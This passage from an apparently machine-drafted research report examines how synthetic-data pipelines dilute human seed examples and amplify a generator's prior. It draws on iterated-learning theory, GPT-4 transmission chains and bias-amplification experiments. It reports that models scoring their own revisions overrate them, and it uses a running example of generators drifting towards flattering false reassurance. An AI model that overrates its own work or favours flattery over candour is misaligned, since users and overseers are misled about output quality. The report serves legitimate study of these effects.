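An average can also hide changes in individual skills. Luo and colleagues used a method from educational testing to estimate which skills Llama-3-8B-Instruct had before and after training on generated problems. A language model listed the skills that each problem required. The researchers then inferred Llama's skills from its pattern of right and wrong answers, assuming that a solver needs all the listed skills to get the right answer, apart from a 10% chance of a slip or a lucky guess.

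On GSM8K, the model improved at problems about data and money, which it already handled well, and got worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weaker. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the generator writing too many problems that use its strongest skills. Each round of training then strengthens those skills and gives the model little practice at its weak ones.

The problems in this test were generated by few-shot synthesis, with human-written seed examples in every prompt. Those examples apparently did not prevent the generator's own strengths from influencing what it wrote. This report calls that effect amplification of the generator's prior. Here it happened through retraining, because the prompts did not reuse any generated output.

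The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Luo and colleagues' pipeline, KITE, identifies weak skills and prompts for problems that practise them. Without that step, the average score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below its score before any training. But no experts checked the lists of skills, and Luo and colleagues describe the skill estimates as a heuristic, not calibrated measurements.

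### Examples to avoid

*FANNO* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses prompt examples to show the generator what to avoid, rather than what to imitate as is usual. It gives Mistral-7B-Instruct a web document and five existing questions labelled as counterexamples. It then instructs the model to write a complex question inspired by the document and completely different from the five, without using their expressions, question types or opening verbs.

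These counterexamples come from a pool that began with about 1,000 questions, which Mistral wrote from 200 web documents by following human-written descriptions of task types and difficulty. New questions that were different enough then joined the pool and could also become counterexamples. FANNO therefore reuses its output and has no human seeds, although people still influenced it through the descriptions and the prompt.

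A score determines which questions go into the next prompt:

score = average quality + C √(2 ln N / n)

N is the total number of selections so far, n is how often this question has been selected, and C controls how much rarely used questions benefit. After 100 selections, with C set to 1, the second term is about 3.0 for a question selected once and 0.96 for one selected ten times, so newly generated questions have an advantage. Longer questions also have an advantage, because Zhu and colleagues measured quality by counting words.

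The questions became longer over successive iterations. The request for complexity was the same in every round, so it can't explain the increase alone. The prompt forbids copying the counterexamples' wording and question types but doesn't restrict length, so longer counterexamples may have encouraged longer questions. If so, a property can spread through reuse even when the prompt includes an instruction to be different.

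It is unclear how this kind of prompt would affect a stance. If a request for an honest letter served as a counterexample, the generator might reasonably avoid both the letter format and the honesty. Zhu and colleagues tested general abilities, not values, and found that adding the iterations and the scoring rule raised the trained model's average from 57.50 to 58.23.

### What recent generators do

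Recent research systems have no standard practice. In *Make LLM Learn to Synthesize from Streaming Experiences through Feedback*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort most existing methods into those that expand seeds and those that start from scratch with a description or a set of rules. Their own system, SynLearner, fills in a prompt template and then trains the generator on scores for its output.

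| System | What the generator receives | Does its output return to later prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| SeDi-Instruct (2025) | Three tasks from a set that was originally human-written | Yes, generated tasks replace seeds with low scores |
| Terminal tasks by Li and colleagues (2026) | A task to make harder | Yes, nothing else remains after the first round |
| MagicBeanStalk, by Lu and colleagues | A seed's subproblems and generated versions of them | Yes, while building problems from the same seed |
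| KITE, by Luo and colleagues | A description of a weak skill | Not as examples, but it does enter the training data |
| SynLearner, by Hu and colleagues | A completed template | Not as examples, but scores on it change the weights |

Prompting with a fixed set of seeds is still common enough that Lu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues use it as a baseline, but the systems they propose work differently. Luo and colleagues also cite the 2025 Magpie paper, whose title describes the method as "prompting aligned LLMs with nothing". These are all research systems, and AI companies' production pipelines may differ.

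Prompting without examples avoids diluting them, but it also removes the evidence they provide about what people want. The output then depends on the instruction and the generator's prior. SynLearner changes that prior by rewarding correct format, fluency, relevance to the task and variety. None of these rewards would favour a candid letter over a flattering one if both were fluent and on topic. Unless people express a preference for candour in the template, the task description or any real examples used for training, which letter is produced depends on what the generator already tends to write.

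## Chains of GPT-4 answers that converge on the model's prior

Pipelines that prompt only with seeds keep the seeds' influence constant. At the other extreme, a transmission chain uses the seed only in the first prompt. Cognitive scientists studied such chains to learn how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that under certain conditions the chain converges to the learners' prior regardless of where it starts.

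### The theorem

In their model, a learner sees some data, such as a few sentences, and infers a hypothesis about the language they come from. The learner then produces new data from this hypothesis, and the next learner sees only that data. All learners share one prior and update it by Bayes' rule. Each learner samples its hypothesis from its posterior, so it adopts a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 30% 30% of the time, even if another is more probable.

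The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that the hypotheses at some step already follow the prior p(h). The probability that a learner at this step produces data d is then

p(d) = Σₕ p(d | h) p(h)

The next learner, on seeing d, adopts hypothesis h with the posterior probability p(d | h) p(h) / p(d). Averaging over all the data this learner might see gives

Σ_d p(d) × [p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)] = p(h) × Σ_d p(d | h) = p(h)

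The p(d) terms cancel, and the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to 1. The next learner's hypotheses therefore also follow the prior, as do those of every later learner. A distribution that stays the same from one learner to the next is called stationary.

A chain that starts elsewhere also approaches the prior, as long as it can eventually reach any hypothesis from any other. Griffiths and Kalish identify the process as a Gibbs sampler, a standard statistical method that draws from the joint distribution of two quantities, here the hypothesis and the data, by redrawing each in turn given the other. Results about Gibbs samplers imply that the distance from the prior shrinks geometrically, by a similar factor at each step. But if no two hypotheses can produce the same data, each learner can always tell which one the previous learner held, and the chain keeps its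 first hypothesis forever.

The seed provides evidence once, whereas the prior affects every step.

### A chain of letters

In the example of the letters telling a friend that his business plan will fail, suppose that without examples the generator aims for candour 40% of the time and for false reassurance 60% of the time. These aims are the two hypotheses. Whichever the aim, 90% of letters read as intended and 10% read as the other kind.

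A candid seed multiplies the 2:3 prior odds of candour by nine, to 6:1, so the generator aims for a candid letter 86% of the time. The resulting letter reads as candid 79% of the time. The next prompt contains only this letter, and the chance that the generator aims for candour falls to 69%. With a reassuring seed, that chance would have started at 7% and risen.

| Step | Chance of a candid aim after a candid seed | After a reassuring seed |
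|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 7% |
| 2 | 69% | 19% |
| 3 | 58% | 27% |
| 5 | 47% | 35% |
| 10 | 41% | 39% |

At each step, the distance from 40% shrinks to 63% of its previous value. This fraction is the carry-over, λ, which measures how much of a property of the prompt's examples remains in a newly generated sample. After ten steps, a reader could barely guess from the letters which seed started the chain.

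The letters still vary. A single chain keeps switching between candour and reassurance, and about 40% of its letters are candid, but they lose their connection with the seed.

### GPT-4 as the learner

According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), when each person in a chain learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers, the answers settled on rising straight lines within one to four generations, whatever relationship the chain began with. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried the same approach with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They wanted to measure the model's prior, so they intended the starting data to lose its influence. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps at temperature 1, where a model samples each word according to its own probabilities.

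The question about men's lifespans works like this (the ages are invented):

1. A program picks a starting age at random from a range that goes up to 150, say 34.
2. The prompt asks GPT-4 what age a random 34-year-old man might reach, and allows only a number as the answer. GPT-4 answers 79.
3. The program picks a new age between 1 and 79, with every age equally likely, say 61.
4. A new prompt asks the same question about a 61-year-old man, and the cycle repeats.

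GPT-4's answer is the hypothesis, and the new age is the data. A current age of 61 rules out shorter lifespans but otherwise says little about when the man will die, so the answer depends mostly on what GPT-4 assumes about men in general. Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the answers stopped depending on the starting age after two steps. Other questions took longer:

| Question | What passes to the next step | Estimated steps to convergence |
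|---|---|---|
| Bias of a coin | Number of heads in 10 flips | 1 |
| Men's lifespans | Current age | 2 |
| Baking time of a cake | Minutes in the oven so far | 3 |
| Running time of a film | Minutes watched so far | 5 |
| How strongly a protein turns a gene on | Counts from 32 DNA fragments | 7 |
| How strongly a protein turns a gene off | Counts from 32 DNA fragments | 8 |
| Length of a pharaoh's reign | Years in power so far | 8 |
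| Length of a poem | Number of one line | 10 |
| Total earnings of a film | Earnings so far | 11 |

Part of the spread probably comes from differences in how much the data narrow down the answer. Most men live to 40, but few films earn $900 million, so GPT-4's next answer after seeing that figure has to stay high. The chain then needs many steps to get back to ordinary films.

The estimates are rough. For the questions about genes, Zhu and Griffiths used the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. With 100 chains, it can miss small differences. Also, when the estimate is 11 steps in a chain of 12, there are almost no later answers to confirm it.

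The coin-flip figure is the least believable. The program flipped a simulated coin ten times and showed the result to GPT-4, which predicted the number of heads in 100 flips. The predicted share became the coin's bias for the next ten flips. The coins started with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. After 12 steps, most of the answers were close to 0% or 100%, which gives a U-shaped graph.

That change is very unlikely to have happened in one step. Even the 70% coin gives ten heads in a row less than 3% of the time, so GPT-4 would have had to make extreme predictions from mixed results. Zhu and Griffiths describe the shift as gradual. If they used the same test here, that would explain the low estimate, because answers can spread from the middle to both ends without becoming higher or lower overall.

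It is also unclear whether the U-shape reflects a prior that coins are usually very biased. Even if GPT-4 simply repeated the share it saw, predicting 70 heads in 100 after 7 in 10, its chains would drift to the extremes, because each batch of ten flips differs from the last by chance. Once a batch came up all heads, GPT-4 would predict 100%, and the simulated coin would never show tails again. In the same way, a small set of prompt examples that began as an even mix of formal and casual samples could become all formal or all casual by chance.

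Zhu and Griffiths checked whether the gene chains had reached a prior that GPT-4 uses elsewhere. They used the answers from the last step as the prior in a Bayesian model, then used that model to predict GPT-4's judgements about new combinations of DNA fragments. For proteins that turn a gene on, the predictions correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's judgements, against 0.85 for a model with a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that turn a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the model with the uniform prior had slightly smaller errors. The chains therefore recovered something useful about GPT-4, but the evidence that it is GPT-4's prior is modest.

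The method can also uncover leanings that a direct question doesn't. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 directly when people would colonise Mars, and its replies were mostly apologies or wide ranges. A chain of questions about Mars, each with a different assumed date for a colony on the Moon, gave a median of 2050.

### Which conditions hold in an example pool

Self-Instruct fully meets one of the theorem's conditions, because GPT-3 wrote all the instructions with the same weights, and therefore the same prior. Zhu and Griffiths point out that keeping the weights fixed also avoids model collapse, in which models trained on generated data lose information about rare events. But as the letters show, a seed can lose its influence even when the weights are fixed.

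Self-Instruct only partly meets the condition that learners sample from their posterior. It cut off unlikely words, which pushed GPT-3 towards its most likely outputs and could make a chain produce them more often than under the prior.

Temperature 1 also doesn't guarantee that a model samples hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability, which the theorem requires. It only makes the model sample words in proportion to their probability. Zhu and Griffiths assume that GPT-4 approximately samples from the posterior and list the assumption as a limitation. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) reuses their proportion-estimation task and proposes a way to tell whether a model's answers are random or deterministic.

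Full repetitions of these experiments on newer models are hard to find, but related chains suggest that the results would depend heavily on the model. In a word-generation task from *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words in 20,000 generations and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, while GPT-5 Nano produced 645. Gemini eventually alternated between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE". These counts don't show whether the models returned to their priors, because we would also need to know what each model writes without the previous word.

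Feeding a model its own output doesn't always erase the influence of the seed. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase a text or translate it into another language and back. Some chains settled into a small set of recurring sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment ended. Whether diversity rose or fell depended partly on the temperature and the first sentence. The theorem requires that every hypothesis be reachable, so it doesn't apply to chains that get stuck.

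A seed's influence also lasts longer when each step passes on more data. The lifespan chain passes on one number, whereas a Self-Instruct prompt contains eight instructions. If the letter chain passed on eight letters at a time, all with the same aim, the generator would almost never mistake that aim, and the seed's effect would take about 109 steps to halve instead of one and a half. However, the two generated instructions in a Self-Instruct prompt can come from different earlier prompts, so they need not share an aim. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) proves that the starting hypothesis can last indefinitely if the amount of data keeps growing.

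Self-Instruct departs furthest from the theorem because it keeps seeds in every prompt. Suppose each prompt in the letter chain contains the original candid seed as well as the latest generated letter. The proof still works, but the 86% that the generator reaches after reading the seed replaces the 40% prior. The chain therefore settles at 86% instead of falling back to 40%. The generated letters eventually stop depending on the first output, but they still depend on the seed.

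Six candid seeds in every prompt would raise the odds of a candid aim to more than 350,000 to 1. Real prompts have a much weaker effect, because language models don't treat every example as equally strong evidence, and Self-Instruct's seeds cover many different tasks. A value that appears in only a few of the 175 seeds will be missing from most prompts.

The theorem also assumes that each learner's output passes directly to the next learner. Self-Instruct's novelty filter doesn't test for candour, but a filter that selects by content can change where the chain ends up because it acts at every step, while a seed appears only once. If the filter discards half of the reassuring letters and the generator tries again after each rejection, the chance of a candid aim settles at 54% instead of 40%, regardless of the seed.

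### Learners with different priors

The theorem requires every learner to have the same prior, but many pipelines use one model to write samples and another to judge them. Others take samples from several generators. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated chains of learners with different priors and found that the learners with the strongest biases have the most influence.

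In one simulation by Navarro and colleagues, learners saw ten sentences of an artificial language, five of which followed a grammatical rule, and then wrote ten sentences for the next learner. Half the learners had a weak bias towards the rule and expected 67% of sentences to follow it, while the other half had a strong bias against it and expected 9%. The average expectation was 38%, but the chain settled at 27%.

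In the mixed chain, the stubborn learners influenced the weakly biased learners more than the reverse. The weakly biased learners followed the rule 36% of the time, far below the 67% they expected, while the stubborn learners rose only from 9% to 17.5%. The stubborn learners needed a lot of evidence before they changed their behaviour, whereas the others readily copied what they saw.

A few stubborn learners can be enough to shift the whole chain. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no preference and 5% strongly favoured the rule. On average, the learners expected about 52% of sentences to follow the rule, but almost 80% did by the end of the chain. In separate simulations, giving each learner more data made the stubborn group even more dominant. If generators behave similarly, longer prompts would preserve the seeds for longer in a pipeline with one generator, but would give the most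 stubborn model more influence in a pipeline with several.

Disagreement among learners doesn't always shift the average. When Navarro and colleagues let bias vary continuously between learners, the average stayed close to that of the priors in five of six cases. The exception was a population where the most extreme learners were also the most confident, and extreme views on one side weren't balanced by extreme views on the other.

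Navarro and colleagues also tested the idea with people. Before the 2016 Australian election, 320 participants read an imaginary friend's suggestion of who would win, then gave their own answer. The friend followed Australian politics but had been drinking. Americans took the suggestion 60% of the time, while Australians tended to choose Malcolm Turnbull whatever the friend said. The researchers then built chains from these answers, using each one as the suggestion for another participant. Turnbull became the most common answer once roughly 10–20% of the participants in a chain were Australian.

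Chains made up only of Americans did not reproduce the Americans' prior either. Americans in a separate group, who assigned probabilities without seeing a suggestion, gave Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister, 23% on average, but he received 42% of the answers in the all-American chains. This may be because the Americans differed among themselves or because their answers were not samples from a posterior. The number of participants was also small enough for chance to matter.

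Even learners with identical priors can deviate from the theorem's prediction if they misjudge how reliable their input is. In another simulation, each juror in a trial could see the previous juror's vote. Every juror started out 60% in favour of one side and treated the previous vote as new evidence that was right 90% of the time, even though the previous juror had seen the same trial. In the long run, jurors voted for that side 67% of the time rather than 60%.

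A generator could make the same mistake with its own letters. If every letter revealed its aim perfectly but the generator still allowed for a 10% chance of misreading it, the share of reassuring letters would settle at 67% instead of the 60% it writes without examples. The generator would amplify its own prior without a second model or a filter.

A filter with fixed standards resembles a stubborn learner because nothing in the pool changes its judgements, while a generator that readily copies its examples resembles a learner with a weak bias. This suggests that the filter's preferences could influence the finished dataset more than the generator's. But Navarro and colleagues' learners all write the next learner's data, whereas a filter only selects, so it can't admit candid letters until the generator writes some, however strongly it favours them.

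## Experiments where reuse strengthens the model's bias

Griffiths and Kalish's chains return to the prior because each learner samples its hypothesis. Ren and colleagues studied learners that always adopt the most probable hypothesis, which can turn a slight preference into near-certainty. Their 2024 experiments used models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. But in one experiment the example pool grows every round, which makes it more like a real pipeline than Zhu and Griffiths' chains of single answers.

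### How a slight leaning becomes near-certainty

In the model behind Ren and colleagues' Proposition 1, a learner reads its predecessor's examples, a filter rules out some hypotheses, and the learner writes new examples from the most probable one left:

hₜ = argmax P(h | dₜ₋₁), for h in H_eff

Here dₜ₋₁ is the set of examples from the previous round, and H_eff is the set of hypotheses the filter allows. According to the proposition, after enough rounds the learners put all their probability on one hypothesis, a peak of the prior within H_eff.

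The letters about the failing business plan show how this can happen. As before, the generator leans 60–40 towards false reassurance, and one letter in ten reads as the other kind. Each prompt now contains the two letters from the previous round. If both letters are of the same kind, the matching aim is most probable. If there is one of each, the evidence cancels out and the prior makes reassurance more probable.

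A generator with a candid aim therefore loses it if either letter misfires, which happens 19% of the time. A generator with a reassuring aim changes only if both letters misfire, which happens 1% of the time. In the long run, 19/(19 + 1) = 95% of the aims are reassuring. The result depends on how many letters each prompt contains:

| Letters in each prompt | Reassuring aims if the generator samples | Reassuring aims if it picks the most probable |
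|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 95% |
| 8 | 60% | 92% |

With one letter per prompt, the evidence always outweighs the prior, so the generator copies that letter's aim and its own bias disappears. Picking the most probable hypothesis therefore isn't guaranteed to amplify the bias in a small, noisy chain. The proof assumes that each round has enough examples to accurately represent the hypothesis behind them.

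Longer prompts preserve a seed for longer here too. With eight letters, a candid aim flips only about once in 200 steps. Ren and colleagues' learner in effect maximises

average log-likelihood per example + (1/m) × log prior

where m is the number of examples. A large m shrinks the prior's share of the sum and slows the change, while a small m makes the chain erratic.

There is also some doubt about which peak the chain reaches. The paper's proof treats the chain as a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard algorithm that climbs step by step and can stop at a peak lower than the highest one, so the proof guarantees only a stationary point, such as a local peak. The conference poster for the same work, *Bias Amplifiction in LLM Evolution* by Ren, Guo and colleagues, gives the endpoint as the allowed hypothesis with the highest prior. If only the paper's weaker claim holds, the seeds could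 still matter in the long run by determining which peak the chain climbs.

A second proposition connects the theory to language models. It states that a model given examples from a copy of itself behaves as if it first picked the most probable hypothesis and then generated text from it. The proof lets the number of examples grow until every other hypothesis has negligible probability. At that point, sampling a hypothesis according to its probability gives the same result as picking the most probable one, so the proof doesn't show which a model does with eight examples in its prompt, and experiments are needed to find out.

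### A rule passed from model to model

The first task is a puzzle about which objects switch on a light. A model reads examples such as "B: off" and "A, B and C: on", and writes a rule such as "A: on, B: off, C: undetermined". It uses the rule to write new examples, and the next copy of the model infers a rule from those. The task suits the theory well because the model commits to one written rule in each round.

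Five objects with three possible statuses each give 243 possible rules. Ren and colleagues calculated each rule's probability from the probabilities the model gave to the words "on", "off" and "undetermined". Over the rounds, almost all the probability moved to a single rule, and it moved faster at lower temperatures. This doesn't prove that the rule was a peak of the model's prior, which nobody could measure because the model needs at least one example to attempt the puzzle.

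The researchers therefore introduced a bias of their own. They renamed one object "screen" and added a sentence to the instructions, such as "Turn off the screen after the experiment." The sentence has nothing to do with the puzzle, but it made the model more likely to write "screen: off" in its rule. The effect was stronger when the sentence came before the examples than after them, and "turn off the screen" had a stronger effect than "close the screen". Different wordings gave six levels of bias.

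They also varied the strength of the evidence. In one version, four objects switched on the light under the true rule, so many examples showed the light on, which made it harder for the model to conclude that the screen was off. In the other, only one object did. The true status of the screen was "undetermined" in both. In the one-object version, where the evidence was weaker, the probability of "screen: off" rose to almost 1 at five of the six levels of bias.

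The instruction had an advantage over the original examples because it appeared in every prompt, while they appeared only in the first. A sentence in a pipeline's prompt template would have the same advantage over the seeds, whether it was careless or deliberate. Ren and colleagues suggest steering the chain by stating a wanted preference in the instructions.

Another version of the task measured how much of the original evidence survived. Each chain started from eight examples that fitted two rules equally well. The rules differed only in the status of the screen, and the planted sentence favoured "off". The table gives the average number of original examples that the final rule explained, followed by the share of chains that ended with "screen: off":

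| Model | No check | Model checks its own rule | External program checks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, older version | 4.8; 70% | 7.0; 40% | 7.7; 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | 5.6; 80% | 6.6; 95% | 7.4; 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4; 90% | 7.0; 60% | 7.5; 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.5; 20% | no result | 6.5; 30% |

Without a check, the final rules contradicted between 1.6 and 3.2 of the eight examples the chain started from. Each round's mistakes became evidence for the next, and nothing in the later prompts could correct them.

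The external program tested each proposed rule against the original eight examples and reported the failures so that the model could revise the rule. This raised the average to between 6.5 and 7.7. Some of the gain probably came from the examples rather than from filtering itself, because the check reintroduced the seeds' information in every round. A filter that judged new samples without using the seeds might have helped less.

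The external check did not weaken the planted bias. The share of chains ending with "screen: off" stayed the same for Claude and rose slightly for the other models. Both rules fitted all eight examples, so the program could not rule out the biased one.

### Acronyms from a growing pool

In the second task, a model invents acronyms and the words they stand for, such as "IL" for "infinite loop". Ren and colleagues called a sample easy if its acronym was among the 60,000 most frequent words in a corpus of American English, and hard otherwise. They expected a drift towards easy acronyms because earlier research had found that language models favour common words.

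The pool started with 20 samples, of which 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 were easy. In each round, the model read examples and wrote 20 new samples, which joined the pool. The researchers compared several ways of choosing the examples, including random draws from the whole pool, the last round's output only, and a "hard" filter that let only hard samples into the prompt. These were the percentages of easy samples in the final round, with the reported spread:

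| Examples in the prompt | Start: 10% easy | Start: 20% | Start: 30% | Start: 40% | Start: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the whole pool | 91.3 ± 1 | 60.0 ± 8 | 96.3 ± 0 | 88.7 ± 3 | 82.5 ± 6 |
| Last round only | 43.8 ± 20 | 93.5 ± 1 | 92.5 ± 0 | 97.5 ± 0 | 96.3 ± 0 |
| "Hard" filter | 21.9 ± 19 | 25.0 ± 43 | 45.0 ± 43 | 33.8 ± 16 | 50.0 ± 23 |

Keeping the seeds in the pool did not reliably preserve the starting mix. With random draws, the share of easy samples rose in all five columns, and in one it went from 10% to 91%. The final share averaged 84% with random draws and 85% when examples came only from the last round. A pipeline that keeps its human examples but draws at random may therefore drift almost as far as one that discards them after the first round.

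It isn't completely clear what "random" meant here. The main text describes draws from the pool, but an appendix describes draws from the previous generation's data. The appendix also says that hard samples were more likely to appear in these prompts than in prompts limited to the previous generation, which makes sense only if the draws included older samples. It is therefore more plausible that the samples were drawn from the whole pool.

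The individual figures are not very reliable. With random draws, the final share goes up and down from left to right, whereas it would rise if the starting mix had a steady effect. The last-round rule gave 44% from one start and 94% from the next. One result is a mean of 25% with a spread of 43 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, it is close to the largest possible for that mean, so most runs must have ended with either almost no easy samples or almost nothing else. That would fit the theory, in which chains commit to one hypothesis, but there are too few runs to establish it.

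The results for the hard filter are also weaker than the text suggests. Ren and colleagues write that the filter held back the bias so well that the average number of easy samples fell below its starting level. In the table, the share of easy samples fell in only one of five columns, from 40% to 34%. It stayed at 50% in another and rose in the other three. The filter still clearly kept the share lower than random draws did.

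This row also shows roughly how strongly the generator leaned toward easy samples. Even with only hard samples in the prompt, between 22% and 50% of the output was easy on average. Similarly, a pipeline that used only candid letters as prompt examples might keep generating flattering ones and have to remove them in every round.

Filters that matched the model's bias had much more control over the results. Two filters favoured easy acronyms but differed on length. Both produced at least 97.5% easy samples from every starting mix, and the acronyms averaged 5.2 to 7.7 letters with the filter for long ones and 4.0 to 4.4 with the filter for short ones. Ren and colleagues also report that the acronyms' average frequency rank shifted although no filter targeted it, and take this as a sign that biases can grow unnoticed. The warning is sensible, but the shift isn't independent evidence for it, because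 they defined easy and hard by frequency rank.

A more basic problem is that the table doesn't report how often the model writes easy acronyms without any examples. If it does so 60% of the time, a final share of 95% means that reuse amplified the model's prior. If it does so 95% of the time, the chain only returned to the prior, as a sampling chain would. In either case, the starting mix lost most of its influence, and the increase in easy acronyms came from the model. But the experiment can't distinguish between Ren and colleagues' theory and Griffiths and Kalish's.

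Neither the light puzzle nor the acronym task measured a value judgement. The researchers first considered a creative writing task, but the models' context could fit at most four examples per generation, too few for useful statistics. The two tasks show that a model's habits can displace the examples in its prompt, but not whether a preference for candour would fade, or how quickly.

### Generators that judge their own output

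A pipeline often has no external program that can check its samples, so the generator has to check them itself. In the light puzzle, the models' own checks raised the number of original examples explained to between 6.6 and 7.0, which was better than with no check, but the external program did better with every model.

The self-check had an inconsistent effect on the planted bias. The share of chains ending with "screen: off" fell for two models and rose for the third. The researchers also counted how often a chain ended at their target rule, which explained all eight examples and had the screen off. The self-check lowered this share from 30% to 15% for Claude and raised it from zero to 35% for the newer GPT-3.5. With so few chains, some of these differences could be due to chance.

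The problem is clearer in Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, who asked six models to improve their own answers repeatedly. In each step, a model criticised its latest answer and revised it, and the revision replaced the old answer only if the model gave it a higher score. The researchers defined self-bias as the average gap between the model's score and the true quality:

self-bias = average of (model's score − true score)

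Translations from Yoruba into English were scored from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. A graduate student rated 50 translations from the start and end of the process. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 points after ten steps. Gemini's overrating grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations had not measurably improved.

Some of this growth follows from the procedure. A revision replaces the old answer only if it scores higher, so a model's scores can't fall, and the gap must widen unless the answers really improve. But a pipeline that chooses its next prompt examples by the generator's own scores would work in much the same way.

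One of the Yoruba sentences was about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 first translated this as four rats without diabetes that had developed it. Two revisions changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated", but the rats still had diabetes. GPT-4 gave the second revision a perfect 0, while the human rater gave it −11, the same as the first attempt.

Accuracy did not improve, but fluency and understandability scored higher on an automatic measure. This result fits the broader argument in *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) that repeated transmission slowly adapts generated text to the preferences of models instead of people.

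Xu and colleagues also found that self-bias increased when a model had more candidates to choose from. When Llama 2 7B selected the translation it scored highest out of 32, it overrated that translation by 20.9 points, compared with 8.8 points when it had only one. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores would produce some overrating even with an unbiased judge, because the winner tends to be a sample that the judge scored too high by chance. Whatever the cause, a pipeline would still put overrated examples in its prompts.

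Another test gives more direct evidence that models favour their own style. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased translations from a separate system. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the original translations too harshly. Paraphrasing lowered the quality, but all three models scored their own paraphrases more generously, relative to quality, than they had scored the originals.

External feedback worked much better. In a further test, a separate evaluator with access to a correct translation gave the models the location and severity of their errors, but no instructions for fixing them. All three models improved over five steps. This test was a favourable case because few pipelines have a correct answer to compare with. For example, there is no reference text for how candid a letter should be.

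Larger models may need less help limiting their self-bias. Llama 2 70B's self-bias levelled off after the fifth step, while that of the 7B and 13B versions kept growing. Today's models might therefore judge their own output more accurately, though this comparison covers only one old family of models and one translation task.

### Tests of the theory with retraining

Retraining can test the same idea if each round trains the model on the previous round's output. Ren and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more likely and a rejected one less likely. In each round, the model wrote several responses to a prompt, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and training used the best and the worst.

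GPT-4 rated the responses as more helpful, but they also became much longer. When the researchers told the ranking model to prefer concise answers, the responses grew more slowly and stayed helpful. A stronger demand for brevity made them less helpful. The experiment shows that a filter's criteria can change the direction of the drift, but not why the responses grew longer, because both the generator and the ranking model may have favoured long answers.

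*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (May 2026), the most detailed test so far, retrained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B over ten generations. Each generation produced 50,000 passages, which became the training data for the next. Training always restarted from the original base model, so only the text carried over between generations. The model's prior stayed the same, as it does when a pipeline reuses samples in prompts.

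The models are biased towards regular grammar. In one result that matched Ren and colleagues' prediction, the share of regular verb forms in English rose steadily from 0.62 to 0.87. By the third generation, "wrung" had become "wringed".

Compositionality, a measure of how consistently similar meanings have similar sentence structures, changed differently. With Llama 2, it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The rise might have come from the model making irregular human text more regular, so the researchers repeated the test with artificial seed text that was already completely regular. Compositionality again rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, and then fell to 0.33. The scores for the two kinds of seed text started 0.11 apart and ended 0.02 apart, so the seeds had lost most of their influence on compositionality.

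The researchers note that Ren and colleagues' theory of steady amplification does not predict this rise and fall, and suggest that the difference comes from retraining. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the theory predicts a steady rise only in the prior probability of the adopted hypothesis, and other properties can still rise and fall.

In a simulation by Ren and colleagues, learners named four coloured shapes, and their prior gave higher probability to languages with shorter descriptions. A language with an arbitrary name for each shape had the lowest prior probability, one with separate symbols for colour and shape had a higher probability, and one with a single name for everything had the highest. If a chain moved through these languages in that order, prior probability would increase at every step, but compositionality would rise and then collapse.

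In the simulation, chains without a filter ended with one name for everything. With a filter that also required the learners to identify shapes from each other's names, the chains ended with a systematic language, even if they had started with a single name for everything.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* found a similar effect in real text. Keeping a random 70% of the passages made no clear difference, and compositionality still fell to 0.33. When the experiment instead kept the 70% that a larger model rated most useful for answering questions, checking consistency and writing summaries, compositionality stayed at 0.48. A judge from another model family gave almost the same result, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on the judge sharing the generator's style.

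The useful filter only slowed the growth of regular grammar, which still reached 0.71. Its criteria did not penalise "wringed", because a passage can answer a question just as well with the wrong past tense.

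## How fast human examples are diluted under each reuse rule

Ren and colleagues' acronym pool drifted far from its 20 seeds, but the results are too noisy to show how quickly the seeds lost their influence. A rough calculation can estimate this and compare the reuse rules. The calculations here use an invented pool with the dimensions of Self-Instruct. It starts with 175 seeds, each prompt contains eight examples, and generated samples join the pool until it holds 52,445 of them. The formulas follow from simple assumptions that real pipelines may not meet.

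### Counting the seeds in a prompt

With uniform draws, each place in a prompt has a 175/(175 + n) chance of going to a seed once the pool holds n generated samples. The expected number of human examples in a prompt is therefore

8 × 175 / (175 + n)

| Generated samples in the pool | Human examples expected per prompt | Prompts with no human example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0% |
| 175 | 4 | 0.4% |
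| 1,225 | 1 | 34% |
| 52,445 | 0.027 | 97% |

If every prompt yields seven usable samples, the most Self-Instruct's format allowed, the average number of seeds per prompt falls to four after 25 prompts and to one after 175, with about 98% of the run remaining. By the end, one prompt in 38 contains a seed.

Under Self-Instruct's quota the count stays at six, and with last-round-only reuse it drops from eight to zero after the first round.

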